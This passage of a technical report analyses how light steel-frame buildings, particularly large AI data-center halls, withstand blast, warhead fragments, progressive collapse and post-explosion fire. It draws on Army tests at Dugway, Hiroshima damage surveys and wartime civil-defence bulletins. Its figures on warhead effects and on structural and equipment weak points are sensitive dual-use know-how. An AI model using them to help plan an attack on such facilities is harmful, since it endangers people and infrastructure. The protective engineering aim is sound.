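- Superficial damage leaves no visible permanent change.
- Moderate damage leaves some permanent bend, which is generally repairable.
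- Heavy damage leaves a component bent beyond repair but still in place.
- Hazardous failure means that the component has failed and may throw debris.
- Blowout means that the blast overwhelms the component and throws debris at significant speed.

When the push is very short, a simpler energy balance gives nearly the same answer as the full equation. The blast gives the member a kinetic energy of I²/(2m) per square metre, where I is the impulse and m is the effective mass per square metre. The member has to absorb that energy by bending:

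I² / (2m) = Ru × (xm − xe/2)

with Ru also expressed per square metre. The mass is on the bottom of the fraction, so a lighter surface has to absorb more energy from the same impulse. An impulse of 210 kPa-ms gives about 60 joules per square metre to a concrete slab of 360 kilograms per square metre. It would give up to 1,700 joules to a steel roof of 13 kilograms per square metre. The steel figure is an upper limit, because a light panel bends and pushes back while the pressure is still acting.

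The model is fast and needs little data, but it covers only the kind of bending the engineer specifies. It leaves out twisting, torn screw holes and the way members support each other, unless the engineer allows for them separately.

### Two small steel buildings at Dugway

The Army also tested whole buildings. *Blast Capacity Evaluation of a Strengthened Steel Building* (Sock, Dobbs and colleagues, 1982) reports seven shots at Dugway in June 1979 against a building 24.4 metres long, 6.1 metres wide and 3.7 metres high. The Army had designed it for ammunition plants, with girts of rolled steel weighing 67 kilograms per metre, far heavier than the folded-sheet girts in a commercial shed, but its walls and roof were ordinary cold-formed panels. Each charge was about 900 kilograms of ammonium nitrate and fuel oil, and crews repaired the damage between shots.

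| Test | Distance from charge | Peak free-field overpressure | Main damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 284 m from a long wall | Not recorded; about 6 kPa on the wall | None visible |
| 2 | 127 m from the same wall | Not recorded | A crack in the concrete at one column base |
| 3 | 63 m from the same wall | 22 kPa | Panel seams opened by about 10 mm; two screws came out |
| 4 | 49 m from the same wall | 24 kPa | Wall panels tore loose at the foundation and girts; roof panels buckled |
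| 5 | 47 m from a corner | 37 kPa | Similar, but somewhat less severe |
| 6 | 43 m from the same corner | 47 kPa | Several foundation screws pulled out; some purlins buckled; a badly installed column bolt broke |
| 7 | 43 m from the opposite long wall | 29 kPa | Most panels on the facing wall ripped off the lowest girt and foundation; roof panels tore loose along the near edge |

The peak pressure measured in Test 7 looks too low. Tests 6 and 7 used the same charge at the same distance, for which the Kingery-Bulmash curves give roughly 50 kPa. The position of the gauges may explain part of the difference. A true pressure closer to 50 kPa would help explain why Test 7 did the most damage to the cladding.

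Sock and colleagues conclude that the building can resist about 48 kPa, but this figure applies to the frame. The panels were already inadequate at 22 kPa, when a panel between two girts bent by 45 millimetres. Its rotation of about 4 degrees was more than four times the limit for a reusable panel. In Test 6 a panel sprang back by 193 millimetres, a rotation of 18 degrees. The main frames stayed elastic throughout. For future buildings, Sock and colleagues recommend larger washers to stop screw heads pulling through the sheet, stronger joints between panels and foundation, and stronger anchor bolts.

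In earlier Army tests, a pre-engineered building of the same size, exposed to charges of the same weight, began to fail at much lower pressures. At 5.1 kPa, the clips joining the girts to the columns twisted as the girts sprang back. At higher pressures, the girt bolts broke, and where the bolts held, the girts stayed bent. At about 8.9 kPa, the columns, girts and panels were all permanently bent.

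The two buildings looked alike from outside, but the strengthened frame was still elastic at five times the pressure that bent the pre-engineered one. The Fairwater campus, with its heavy steel skeleton, may be closer to the strengthened building, and a converted warehouse closer to the pre-engineered one. Both buildings were too small to represent a data hall well. Each covered about 150 square metres and was only 6 metres wide, so the blast pressed on both long walls within a few hundredths of a second. In a hall 60 metres wide, the wave reaches the far wall much later and is much weaker, and a charge near one end of a long hall may hardly load the frames at the other.

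### When the cladding fails first

Once a panel tears free, it no longer transfers blast load to the frame. The pressure then acts only on the columns and girts, whose combined area is a small fraction of the wall's. Weak cladding could therefore protect the frame by failing before it transfers the full blast load.

The Dugway results give this idea some support. In the last five tests, the sideways movement near the top of a centre-frame column stayed between 27 and 34 millimetres, although the recorded pressure varied by a factor of two. Part of the reason is that two of the charges stood off a corner instead of facing a long wall. In Test 7, however, the end frame's measured movement did not match the calculations, which Sock and colleagues attribute to panels failing and relieving the load.

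The frame swayed away from the charge, then swung back just as suction on the front wall and pressure on the back wall were both forcing it towards the charge. It then swung away again and reached its largest movement after nearly all the load had gone. A calculation that leaves out suction would not reproduce this motion.

Cladding that blows in easily can spare the frame, but it does little to protect the contents. Even in the strengthened building, where most of the cladding stayed on, the seams let in enough air to raise the inside pressure to about 16 per cent of the pressure outside. The pre-engineered building leaked more. When panels come off, the contents are exposed to flying metal, dust and rain. A warehouse owner might accept that, since new cladding costs much less than new frames. In a data hall, the equipment is worth many times the whole shell, so cladding that blows in easily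 could be the more expensive choice.

### Steel frames at Hiroshima and Nagasaki

The largest set of damage records for light steel frames comes from the atomic bombings of 1945. Lulejian & Associates' *Statistical Analysis of Japanese Structural Damage Data* (1977) covers 713 buildings, including 90 single-storey light steel frames, 43 in Hiroshima and 47 in Nagasaki. American survey teams inspected most of them about eleven weeks after the bombings. The analysis leaves out buildings where fire hid the blast damage and buildings that were also hit by conventional bombs.

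The survey teams used two grades of damage. Superficial damage meant lost roofing and wall cladding or damaged purlins. Structural damage meant that columns, beams or trusses needed replacing, or propping up during repair. In the main analysis, a building counts as damaged at a given grade if at least half of it reached that grade.

By that measure, a light steel frame had an even chance of superficial damage at an overpressure of 1.88 psi (13 kPa). For structural damage, Lulejian & Associates used the pressure of the wind behind the blast front, because wind exerts much of the load on a bare frame. The frame had an even chance of structural damage at a wind pressure of 0.47 psi (3.2 kPa), which in an ideal blast wave follows a front with an overpressure of about 31 kPa.

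The spread around these middle values was wide. Lulejian & Associates express it as a "distance-damage sigma", which was 0.39 for structural damage and 0.23 for superficial damage. A sigma of 0.39 means that about two thirds of the buildings would first suffer structural damage at between two thirds of the middle distance and one and a half times it. Some of that spread comes from a few unusual buildings. Among the 78 with ordinary steel columns, leaving out one building in Nagasaki cut the sigma from 0.33 to 0.27.

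The records also allowed a test of the fuse idea, because some buildings had corrugated asbestos cladding, which shatters quickly, and others had corrugated iron, which stays attached longer and should pass more force to the frame. The analysts expected the frames behind corrugated iron to fail at lower pressures. Their estimates showed the opposite, but they advised extreme distrust of that result. The fuse effect may still be real, but the Japanese data do not confirm it.

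These figures do not apply directly to a warhead of a few hundred kilograms. The bombs had yields of about 12 and 22 kilotons, and their blast lasted roughly 30 times as long as that of 500 kilograms of TNT would at the same overpressure. Each bomb also surrounded whole buildings with high pressure, while a small charge loads one part of a large hall at a time.

The pre-engineered building bent permanently at 8.9 kPa, well below the 31 kPa that the Japanese figures imply, even though the Japanese frames would be expected, for the reasons above, to fail at lower pressures than the Dugway buildings. These pressures are for different kinds of damage, since a column can bend slightly without needing replacement. Construction probably also explains some of the difference. The Japanese buildings included factories with rolled or latticed steel columns, and few of them probably had as little strength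 beyond their design loads as a modern kit building.

### The school at West, Texas

On 17 April 2013 a fire at a fertiliser store in West, Texas, set off ammonium nitrate and killed 15 people. The US Chemical Safety Board hired the engineering consultancy ABS Group to survey the damage. Harrison, the consultancy's technical director, estimates from the pattern of damage to houses that the explosion was equivalent to 25,000 pounds (about 11 tonnes) of TNT.

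West Intermediate School stood about 700 feet (210 metres) from the explosion, where the free-field overpressure was about 2.5 psi (17 kPa). The wing nearest the explosion was a pre-engineered metal building. Other parts, including the gymnasium, had load-bearing precast concrete walls under a steel-joist roof. Both kinds of construction were exposed to nearly the same blast, but the metal wing also burned. Harrison reports heavy blast damage to that wing but could not assess it because of the fire damage. The metal wing's worse condition therefore does not show that metal frames resist blast less well than precast concrete.

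Above the classrooms in the centre of the school, the blast shifted an air conditioner on the roof and came in through its duct. The roof also moved, and together these effects brought the ceilings, lights and insulation down onto the desks. A room can evidently suffer heavy damage inside while its roof stays up. This is relevant to data halls, which also have large openings for air.

A second school, West High School, was about 1,500 feet (460 metres) from the explosion, where the Kingery-Bulmash curves give only about 6 kPa. It had concrete-block walls and a steel-joist roof. The roof of its large gymnasium collapsed because the wall facing the explosion pushed inwards against the roof's edge, adding to the roof's own load, and the main roof girders failed under this sideways force. Wide data halls may have the same weakness if their roofs brace heavy walls.

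ABS Group also measured permanent bends in 20 metal buildings around the town, and engineers calculated the smallest charge that would explain the damage to each. The average was 20,000 pounds, somewhat below the 25,000 that best fitted the houses, but the estimates varied very widely. Harrison gives several possible reasons, including air leaking into the buildings and bent sheets resisting the load by stretching, which makes them stronger than bending theory predicts.

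### Do simple methods overstate the damage?

Engineers disagree about how far to trust the single-degree-of-freedom model for metal buildings. Wesevich, Milner and colleagues, in *Improved Blast Capacity of Pre-engineered Metal Buildings*, argue that it predicts far too much damage and leads owners to pay for unnecessary strengthening. They took the drawings of a real pre-engineered building, about 18 by 30 metres and 7.6 metres high at the eaves, and calculated its response to a blast of 4.8 kPa and 138 kPa-ms. They compared how far the front-wall girts rotated in several increasingly detailed analyses.

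| Method | Largest girt rotation | Approximate movement at mid-span |
|---|---|---|
| Single-degree-of-freedom | More than 25° for most girts | More than 1.4 m |
| Finite-element model of the whole building | 10.5° | 0.56 m |
| The same, with the air inside | 5.7° | 0.30 m |
| Building and blast calculated together | 3.4° | 0.18 m |

A finite-element model divides the structure into thousands of small pieces, so it includes twisting, the stiffening effect of the cladding and the flexibility of the frames. The third method adds the air behind the wall, which pushes back as the moving wall compresses it. In the fourth calculation, the pressure near the front wall was about 7.9 kPa outside and 1.7 kPa inside. All the methods predicted very little damage to the main frames.

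Not all of the improvement applies to a warhead. The last calculation used a vapour cloud explosion, in which the pressure rises gradually and reflects less strongly than a sharp front. The third result, 5.7 degrees, is probably a fairer guide for high explosives. Wesevich and colleagues also assumed a sealed building without doors or windows, and treated the joints between girts and frames as welded. In the Army's tests, those joints and the panel screws were among the first parts to fail. Wesevich and colleagues say their findings need confirmation from field tests. Their employer, Thornton Tomasetti, developed the finite-element and airflow programs they recommend.

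Other sources show that methods of assessing blast damage can overstate it. The US Army Corps of Engineers uses a table to convert damage to components into a grade for the whole building. *Damage Level Matrix and Damage Curves for Buildings* (2012) reports that this table can greatly overstate the damage when a steel building has weak siding. At Dugway, the Army's frame-analysis program predicted yielding at the beam-column joints in every test analysed, but inspectors found no such damage.

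ABS Group's *Debunking the Top 3 Myths About Blast Hazards* describes pre-engineered metal buildings as having "little to no reserve capacity" and warns that even low blast loads can cause significant damage. Waclawczyk and Whitney, who also work for the firm, reviewed guides that let owners skip a structural check below a certain blast pressure, which ranged from 0.3 to 2 psi (2 to 14 kPa). The common rule of thumb of 1 psi (7 kPa) seems too high to them because construction varies so widely. They show that similar-looking walls or roof joists can differ about twofold in the pressure they resist.

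The 5.1 kPa test on the pre-engineered building at Dugway suggests that the simple model does overstate how far girts bend. The girts spanned 6.1 metres, as most do in Wesevich's building, and the load was close to the one in the calculations. The simple model predicts that such girts would bow inwards by more than a metre, but Sock and colleagues mention only twisted clips at that pressure. The match is not exact, because the Dugway wall was half as high and the reflected pressure on it would have fallen sooner. The test also supports ABS Group's warning, since the connections were already failing at a pressure below the 1 psi rule of thumb.

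The simple model is therefore a reasonable first check, and a building that passes it is probably safe from serious frame damage. If a building fails, it may deserve a more detailed calculation before the owner pays for new steel, and that calculation should include the screws, clips and bolts.

### Published damage levels

The table below lists the results in order of severity and gives incident overpressures. At the lower pressures, a wall facing the explosion receives roughly twice the incident overpressure. Impulses marked "calculated" come from the Kingery-Bulmash curves, with the Army's 900 kilograms treated as equivalent to 740 kilograms of TNT. The rows cover different buildings and use different definitions of damage, so they do not form a single scale.

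| Damage | Overpressure | Impulse or duration | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guides' limits for skipping a structural check | 2–14 kPa | Often not stated | Waclawczyk and Whitney |
| Damage to metal or brick cladding | 3–10 kPa | Not stated | Waclawczyk and Whitney |
| Front girts of a pre-engineered building rotate by 3° to more than 25°, depending on the method | 4.8 kPa | 138 kPa-ms | Wesevich and colleagues |
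| Girt clips twist in a pre-engineered building | 5.1 kPa | About 130 kPa-ms, calculated | Sock and colleagues |
| Wide steel roof on block walls collapses | About 6 kPa, calculated | About 350 kPa-ms, calculated | Harrison |
| Columns, girts and panels of a pre-engineered building bend permanently | 8.9 kPa | About 190 kPa-ms, calculated | Sock and colleagues |
| Light ribbed panel on rigid supports bends permanently | Between 9 and 14 kPa | About 50 ms | Stea and colleagues |
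| Even chance that a light steel frame loses cladding or has damaged purlins over half the building | 13 kPa | Nuclear, up to about 1 s | Lulejian & Associates |
| Panel seams open and screws come out of a strengthened building | 22 kPa | About 350 kPa-ms, calculated | Sock and colleagues |
| Most of the facing wall's panels rip loose from a strengthened building; frame stays elastic | 29 kPa recorded, probably nearer 50 | About 550 kPa-ms, calculated | Sock and colleagues |
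| Even chance of structural damage to half of a light steel frame | About 31 kPa, from a wind pressure of 3.2 kPa | Nuclear, up to about 1 s | Lulejian & Associates |

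## Direct hits on the roof or walls

The thin metal roof of a steel-frame hall stops almost no heavy objects. *Protective Construction*, a United States Office of Civilian Defense bulletin for engineers, revised in 1942, called for between 3 and 4 inches of reinforced concrete to keep out a 1-kilogram incendiary bomb falling at about 90 metres per second. The 50-kilogram warhead of a Shahed drone flying at 50 metres per second has about 15 times that bomb's kinetic energy, not counting the engine and airframe.

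A warhead that hits the building directly may explode at the roof or wall, or inside the hall. Distance is the main thing that weakens a blast outdoors, but in a direct hit the nearest bay is too close for distance to protect it. The building also encloses part of the explosion.

### Shock first, then hot gas

Within a few milliseconds the shock wave reaches the floor, the nearest racks and the underside of the roof. Each surface reflects the wave, and a head-on reflection at least doubles the pressure, as on an outside wall. A rack or beam near the explosion can be pushed several times in quick succession, first by the direct wave and then by reflections.

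Light panels reflect part of the shock wave back into a room, because even a thin sheet takes time to start moving. Designers had assumed that such panels would let the shock straight out, until tests showed the reflection. The United States Office of Civilian Defense described the same effect in single-storey factories and warned that light blow-off panels would not generally protect the structure close to a bomb.

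Hot gas causes a second, slower load. The explosion's products mix with the air and heat it, and in a closed room the pressure has nowhere to go. Engineers call this gas pressure, or quasi-static pressure, because it can last long enough to act on a wall much like a steady load. A rough upper estimate for a sealed space is

P = 0.4 × E / V

where P is the pressure rise in pascals, E is the heat released in joules and V is the volume in cubic metres. The factor 0.4 is a property of air at ordinary temperatures and falls somewhat in very hot gas. TNT that burns completely in air releases about 14.5 megajoules per kilogram. For 50 kilograms, the formula gives about 290 kPa in a sealed room of 1,000 cubic metres. In a hall 60 metres wide, 300 metres long and 10 metres high, it gives 1.6 kPa.

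### Why a large hall vents sooner

The hall never reaches the average pressure of 1.6 kPa. A pressure wave takes nearly half a second to travel from the middle of the hall to either end. In the meantime, the pressure is much higher near the explosion, and the panels there give way first.

Panels open quickly because they are light. Under a steady pressure of 10 kPa, and ignoring its fasteners, a roof of 15 kilograms per square metre would move about 80 centimetres in 50 milliseconds, while a concrete slab of 360 kilograms per square metre would move about 3.5 centimetres. The hall also has far more surface that can open than a concrete room does. Its roof alone provides 0.1 square metres per cubic metre of interior space, about 20 times as much as a concrete room 10 metres square and 4 metres high with one ordinary door.

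The United States Office of Civilian Defense reported from wartime experience that in very large buildings with open floors and high roofs, a bomb could explode almost as it would in open air and do little or no damage to the structure. In small rooms, an explosion could completely break up the walls and ceiling. Bombs that burst on or inside one-storey factories still usually destroyed large parts of the roof covering, particularly glass and asbestos cement. Heavier roofing with stronger fastenings could stay on long enough for the pressure inside to bend the frame.

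A data building contains both kinds of space. Switchgear, batteries and control equipment often have their own rooms, some with concrete or block walls, and gas pressure would stay higher there for longer. In a two-storey building such as Fairwater, the upper floor also closes off the top of the lower storey. According to the bulletin, an upper floor that merely rests on its beams can lift and spare the frame, but everything on it is likely to be lost. Anchoring the floor protects the contents better but may worsen the damage to the frame.

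### Fragments and what they hit

A direct hit throws fragments from both the weapon and the broken building. The United States Office of Civilian Defense said that fragments of the weapon's case often start at 1,500 to 2,100 metres per second, and some at nearly 3,000. It said they could kill at 200 yards (180 metres) or more.

Air slows small fragments much faster than large ones. A page of a US naval design manual, reproduced by Integrated Publishing, gives the speed after a distance R as

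V = Vo × e^(−k × R), with k = ρ × C × A / m

Vo is the fragment's starting speed, ρ the density of air, C a drag coefficient, A the area the fragment presents to the air and m its mass. A smaller fragment has more area relative to its mass, so its k is larger. The manual treats the speed as unchanged over roughly the first 20 feet (6 metres).

With typical values for compact steel fragments, a 1-gram fragment loses half its speed in about 17 metres and a 10-gram fragment in about 37 metres. If both start at 1,800 metres per second and cross a 60-metre hall without hitting anything, the smaller one reaches the far side at about 160 metres per second and the larger one at nearly 600. In a working data hall, most fragments would hit something sooner. Rows of racks would partly shield the rows behind them, but the equipment in front would be damaged.

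Steel columns withstand fragments fairly well. A fragment may dent or pierce a column's edge, but it removes little of the load-bearing steel, and the bulletin found that fragments did not ordinarily threaten a building's stability. A close explosion can damage concrete beams and columns more, because fragments knock pieces off and expose the reinforcing bars. This may matter in data centers with precast concrete frames.

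Electronic equipment has no comparable reserve. A rack's thin steel door offers little resistance, and one fragment through a circuit board can stop a server. A cut power feed or punctured coolant pipe stops every rack it supplies, and the pipe may also spray liquid over equipment that the explosion missed. Some factories of the 1940s had a similar weakness because they drove many machines from one overhead shaft. The United States Office of Civilian Defense observed that damage was usually less extensive where each machine had its own power. By the same reasoning, a hall with several independent cooling loops should lose fewer racks to one punctured pipe than a hall with a single loop.

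### Walls that stop fragments

The bulletin lists the wall thickness needed to protect against blast and fragments from a 500-pound (227-kilogram) demolition bomb 50 feet (15 metres) away. According to a note, the same walls kept out fragments at half that distance in recent tests, except in rare cases.

| Wall | Thickness |
|---|---|
| Reinforced concrete | 12 in (300 mm) |
| Reinforced brick | 13 in (330 mm) |
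| Ordinary brick in cement or cement-lime mortar | 13 in (330 mm) |
| Plain concrete | 15 in (380 mm) |
| Sand or gravel between boards or corrugated iron | 24 in (610 mm) |
| Sandbags | 30 in (760 mm) |

By comparison, the thin cladding of a steel-frame hall gives no useful protection against fragments. The concrete wall in the table weighs about 730 kilograms per square metre and needs its own foundation. The table's figures do not cover a wall that the weapon strikes or explodes against.

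Modern designers calculate the barrier for each case. WBDG's *UFC 3-340-02 Structures to Resist the Effects of Accidental Explosions* describes an American military manual, still in force, for buildings where people make, store or dispose of explosives. The manual is mainly meant to stop an explosion from spreading between structures, or between parts of one structure, and to protect people and valuable equipment. The owner of a data hall also wants to keep damage in one room from reaching the next.

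In an open hall, fragments can travel a long way and damage equipment far from the explosion. The United States Office of Civilian Defense therefore often favoured baffle walls, which are internal walls that break up the space, while accepting that they make the damage near the bomb worse. This is partly because the gas from an explosion produces a higher pressure in a smaller space. By the gas formula, dividing the 180,000-cubic-metre hall into ten sealed rooms would raise the estimated pressure from 50 kilograms of TNT from 1.6 kPa to 16 kPa in the room with the explosion, though a light roof would still open and release much of it.

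A baffle that stops short of the roof would catch fragments flying level while leaving the gas a way out. It would not catch fragments from above or contain smoke. The bulletin recommended arranging baffles so that a falling one would not add to the damage to the building. It also recommended brick or concrete over sandbags near machinery, since burst bags throw out abrasive sand. In a data hall, sand and dust could also get into fans and filters.

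Layout can provide some of the same protection as heavy walls. The bulletin's ideal was to separate machines that did the same job so that one bomb could not damage many of them, specially protect any machine without a duplicate, and store spares away from the main buildings. An AI campus can easily do this with spare pumps and switchgear, but it is harder with the servers, which have to sit close together.

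### When damage spreads beyond a few bays

A hit that destroys cladding, purlins and one main frame need not bring down the rest of the hall. In a hall 60 metres wide and 300 metres long, with portal frames 8 metres apart, each frame supports about 480 square metres of roof. If one frame collapses, the bays on both sides lose a support, and about 960 square metres, or roughly 5 per cent of the roof, may sag or fall. The purlins may carry some of this load to the neighbouring frames by hanging between them like ropes, if their bolts and clips hold.

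When a frame fails, the neighbouring frames suddenly take on its load, which can double its effect. If they fail too, they pass an even larger load to the frames beyond them. Engineers call this progressive collapse. It is more likely in a hall with little strength to spare beyond its ordinary loads.

The roof layout also affects how far damage spreads. To keep the floor clear, some designers leave out columns and rest several roof trusses on a larger one, but all the bays on the larger truss then depend on it. A second route for the load, such as a roof beam that runs continuously over several columns, can limit how much of the roof is lost. Along the length of the building, a row of frames that relies on one braced bay for stability may lean or fold if that bay is lost, even if the frames are sound. Bracing several bays leaves some bracing in place if one is lost.

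The United States Office of Civilian Defense advised designers of industrial buildings with light roofs to ensure, if possible, that losing one roof girder or column would not overload its neighbours. It recommended joints between roof and columns strong enough to hold if a column bent or its base moved sideways. It also advised against bonding wall panels to the columns, because a blast on the wall would then damage the frame. *Structural Damage from Air Blast* lists ductility, strong joints, spare supports and diagonal bracing among the sources of a building's strength, and notes that some are hard to see from outside. An owner would need the drawings to judge those.

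Strong joints can spread a collapse, because a falling roof that stays attached to the next frame can pull that frame over. Long buildings may therefore benefit from a deliberate structural break. The expansion joints in long data halls, which have double rows of columns, provide one if no structural member crosses the gap and each side has its own bracing. A collapse on one side should then be less likely to pull down the other, though falling steel could still strike it. Fire can also spread across the joint, and pipes and cables often cross it, so both parts may stop working even if only one collapses.

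An 18-tonne rooftop chiller weighs as much as about 1,200 square metres of light roof. If its supports fail, it can fall through the hall, taking pipes and cables with it, and a neighbouring frame that picks up part of its weight must carry far more than a few extra purlins. However, the heavier steel in a roof built for chillers may survive damage that would bring down a plain warehouse roof. Placing the chillers on the ground removes the falling weight but leaves the hall with the lighter roof.

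### What the wartime surveys measured

The largest body of evidence on bombed factories comes from the Second World War. In 1944 the US government set up the United States Strategic Bombing Survey to study the results of its air attacks on Germany, and later on Japan. The Survey's report *The Effects of The Atomic Bomb on Hiroshima, Japan, Volume I* (1947) sets out the classes its teams used for single-storey industrial buildings.

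| Group | Travelling cranes | Usual span | Usual height at eaves | Floor area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | Under 75 ft (23 m) | Under 25 ft (7.6 m) | At least 10,000 sq ft (930 m²) |
| B | Yes | Any | Over 30 ft (9 m) for heavy cranes | At least 10,000 sq ft |
| C | No | Over 75 ft | Over 25 ft | At least 10,000 sq ft |
| D | Any | Any | Any | Under 10,000 sq ft |

The span is the distance between supports, so a 60-metre-wide data hall with several lines of internal columns could fall in group A, and one with long trusses in group C. Either would be extremely large for its group, as one Abilene building covers about 48 times the minimum area. The Survey also rated the groups' vulnerability to high explosives and placed crane buildings among the least vulnerable, presumably because their frames have to carry the cranes.

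The teams graded the building and its contents separately. For the building, they used the structural and superficial grades that Lulejian & Associates later analysed. They rated damage to machinery as "total" if it was not worth repairing, "heavy" if the repair was beyond the factory's own maintenance staff, and "slight" if the staff could manage it. They classed other contents as either unusable or usable after repair or reprocessing. Separate grades would suit a data center well, since an insurer could record a sound frame with ruined servers, or the reverse.

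To compare the effects of different bombs on different buildings, the United States Strategic Bombing Survey (USSBS) calculated a "mean area of effectiveness", the average area of damage per bomb for one class of building. Its *Heavy explosive damage data and calculated mean area of effectiveness values* covers 20 industrial targets in Japan. This average describes past attacks and does not predict the result of a single hit. The same bomb could strip panels from an open bay, bring down several trusses in a weaker building, or wreck a small room and leave the rest of the factory standing.

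Such averages depend heavily on the circumstances of the attack, as the Hiroshima figures show. For one-storey light steel frames, the United States Strategic Bombing Survey calculated an area of 3.4 square miles (8.8 square kilometres), but warned that the samples were too small and that the result applied only to one bomb exploding at one height. Scaling the figure down to a warhead of a few hundred kilograms would make no sense, because an atomic bomb loads whole buildings at once.

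The United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *The Effects of The Atomic Bomb on Hiroshima, Japan, Volume III* (1947) examined machine tools such as lathes and presses in 19 one-storey workshops. Five had steel frames, and blast structurally damaged 42 per cent of their combined floor area. Falling debris did not seriously damage any machine tools in these five. The frames leaned and bent without dropping heavy members, and the sheeting that fell was light. Fire burned out three of the five and seriously damaged every machine tool in those three.

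The two steel workshops that did not burn had structural damage over 18 and 47 per cent of their floor area, and superficial damage over the rest. All their machine tools were slightly damaged, but only by exposure to the weather. The Survey thought that greasing the machines within a few days would have prevented most such damage. In the wood-frame workshops, falling overhead shafts and pulleys caused most of the serious debris damage. A data hall also has heavy equipment overhead, including power feeds, cable trays and coolant pipes.

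These findings suggest that a light roof can fall without crushing sturdy equipment beneath it. They provide little evidence about fragment damage, because the bomb exploded about 600 metres above the ground and the Survey attributed the damage to debris, fire and weather. The machines were also cast iron and could stand in the rain for days and need only minor repairs, whereas water or wet dust can ruin a running server within minutes.

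Many wartime factories had brittle asbestos-cement or glass roofs. Most of the bombs were unguided and arrived in large numbers, so damage from several explosions could overlap, whereas a modern missile may arrive alone. The wartime surveys are still a good guide to grading damage and to distinguishing the loss of a roof from the loss of what is under it, but their average damage areas are a poor basis for estimating losses in a data hall.

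## Fire, smoke and water after the explosion

In the steel-frame workshops at Hiroshima, fire damaged the machine tools far more than falling debris did. The same can happen in a modern hall, where the explosion may open only a few bays but a fire that starts there can burn for hours and spread to the rest of the building.

### How the fire starts

A warhead's fireball lasts well under a second, which is long enough to light vapour, dust or torn packaging, but thick solids such as timber and bundled cable usually need longer heating. The National Security Resources Board's *Fire Effects of Bombing Attacks* (1950), a summary of American wartime surveys, found that high-explosive bombs started relatively few of the fires in German cities and that incendiary bombs started most.

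Drones and cruise missiles may start fires more readily than those high-explosive bombs did, because their leftover petrol or jet fuel can splash over cables and packaging and burn for minutes, perhaps long enough to ignite them.

A data hall also has ignition sources. A severed power cable can arc as long as it has power, and data centers have several power sources. When the grid fails, battery-backed uninterruptible power supplies (UPS) take over at once, and diesel generators start soon afterwards. In March 2021, firefighters saw arcs in a power room at a burning OVHcloud data center in Strasbourg, France. BEA-RI's *Rapport d'enquête sur l'incendie au sein du centre de stockage de données* (2022), the official French investigation, estimates that the batteries could supply current for about 20 minutes after the grid and generators were off.

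Lithium-ion batteries can catch fire without an external spark. Crushing, piercing or heating a cell can short-circuit it internally, and the heat then sets off neighbouring cells (thermal runaway). Talib (2025), in *South Korean data center fire sparks a stark reminder*, notes that some types keep burning without oxygen from the air. EPRI's *Failure Event*, an entry in a database of battery fires, records a fire at a steel plant in Pohang, South Korea, in June 2025 that lasted 29 hours, burned 8,392 battery modules and destroyed a two-storey building of 1,127 square metres.

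### How it spreads

Some roofs help a fire to spread. In an insulated panel, the foam can burn between the steel skins, where water from a hose hardly reaches it. On a flat roof, heat passes through the thin steel deck and melts or vaporises the foam and waterproofing above, and the liquid or vapour can leak back down and feed the fire.

The best-known example is the fire of August 1953 at General Motors' transmission plant in Livonia, Michigan, a single-storey steel building of about 140,000 square metres. Sparks from a cutting torch lit a flammable liquid. Burning tar dripped through the roof deck, and with no fire walls to stop it, the fire destroyed almost the entire plant.

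Cable trays can carry fire along a hall above the racks and drop burning plastic on them. A 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama damaged more than 1,600 cables and left soot throughout one reactor building, according to *A Literature Review of the Effects of Smoke from a Fire*, a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. But a data hall holds much less fuel than a warehouse with goods stacked to the roof. It holds the most fuel while crews are installing servers, because crates, foam and plastic wrapping lie among the racks.

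Holes blown in the roof let out heat and smoke, which keeps the steel cooler and helps firefighters. They also let in fresh air that feeds the fire, and wind through missing wall panels can drive flames along the building.

### Broken sprinklers, open fire doors and late firefighters

An explosion can damage a building's fire protection before it is needed. Sprinkler pipes usually hang from the roof steel, so a blast that drops or shakes the purlins can break the pipe joints. Water then pours out at the break, and the sprinklers beyond it may get too little. A pressure of 5 kPa exerts about a tonne of force on a 2-square-metre fire door, enough to bend the door or break its latch. Cracked walls and loosened seals around cables also let smoke through. Gas extinguishing systems need a closed room, because a missing panel lets the gas escape.

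Bombs also broke water mains under German cities. Cities built reserve tanks, but the National Security Resources Board notes that firefighters often pumped the street-level ones dry because nobody had provided a way to refill them.

Firefighters may also arrive late. In a March 1941 attack on Hamburg, residents and fireguards put out 34 per cent of the 1,318 small incendiary bombs that fell on houses. When an attack included high explosives, fireguards generally stayed in their shelters until they thought it was over, and by then the fires were too large for them. Repeated air alerts can cause the same delay today if crews have to take cover each time. Smoke can also make it take substantially longer to reach the fire, set up, search and bring the fire under control. NRC's *Issue 148*, on firefighting in nuclear plants, attributes up to 75 per cent of the response time to these tasks.

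### What heat does to the steel frame

Steel loses strength and stiffness long before it melts. The European design code for steel in fire, Eurocode 3 Part 1-2, gives the share that remains at each temperature:

| Steel temperature | Strength of ordinary rolled sections | Strength of thin cold-formed sections | Stiffness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 °C | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 300 °C | 100% | 78% | 80% |
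| 400 °C | 100% | 65% | 70% |
| 500 °C | 78% | 53% | 60% |
| 600 °C | 47% | 30% | 31% |
| 700 °C | 23% | 13% | 13% |
| 800 °C | 11% | 7% | 9% |

The main frames are normally rolled or welded sections, and the purlins are cold-formed. A heated beam fails when its remaining strength drops below that needed to carry its load. If a light roof without snow uses 30 per cent of a rolled beam's strength, the beam fails at about 670 °C. If rooftop chillers raise that share to 60 per cent, it fails at about 560 °C. These figures ignore buckling, which can cause failure at lower temperatures.

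Thin members also heat up faster. The rate at which a bare steel member warms is roughly

rate = q × (A/V) / (c × ρ)

where q is the heat absorbed per square metre of surface, A/V is the member's surface area divided by its volume, c is the heat capacity of steel (about 600 joules per kilogram per degree) and ρ is its density. At 20 kilowatts per square metre, a stout column with an A/V of 100 per metre warms by about 25 °C a minute. A purlin 2 millimetres thick has an A/V of about 1,000 and warms ten times as fast, until it approaches the temperature of the surrounding gas. The purlins over a fire can therefore fail within minutes, while the main frame is still fairly cool.

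A long roof beam first expands as it heats. At 500 °C, a 30-metre beam is about 20 centimetres longer than when cold, and it pushes the tops of its columns outwards. As it softens it sags, and eventually it hangs between the columns like a rope and pulls them inwards with a force of

H = w × L² / (8 × s)

where w is the load per metre, L is the span and s is the sag. Suppose the roof and its steelwork weigh 30 kilograms per square metre and the frames stand 8 metres apart. A 30-metre beam that sags by 3 metres then pulls on each column with a force of about 9 tonnes. The usual nominally pinned bases do little to resist this, so the outer columns can lean inwards and take the walls with them. Where a wall must stay up because it stands close to a site boundary, British designers make the column bases strong enough to resist the pull.

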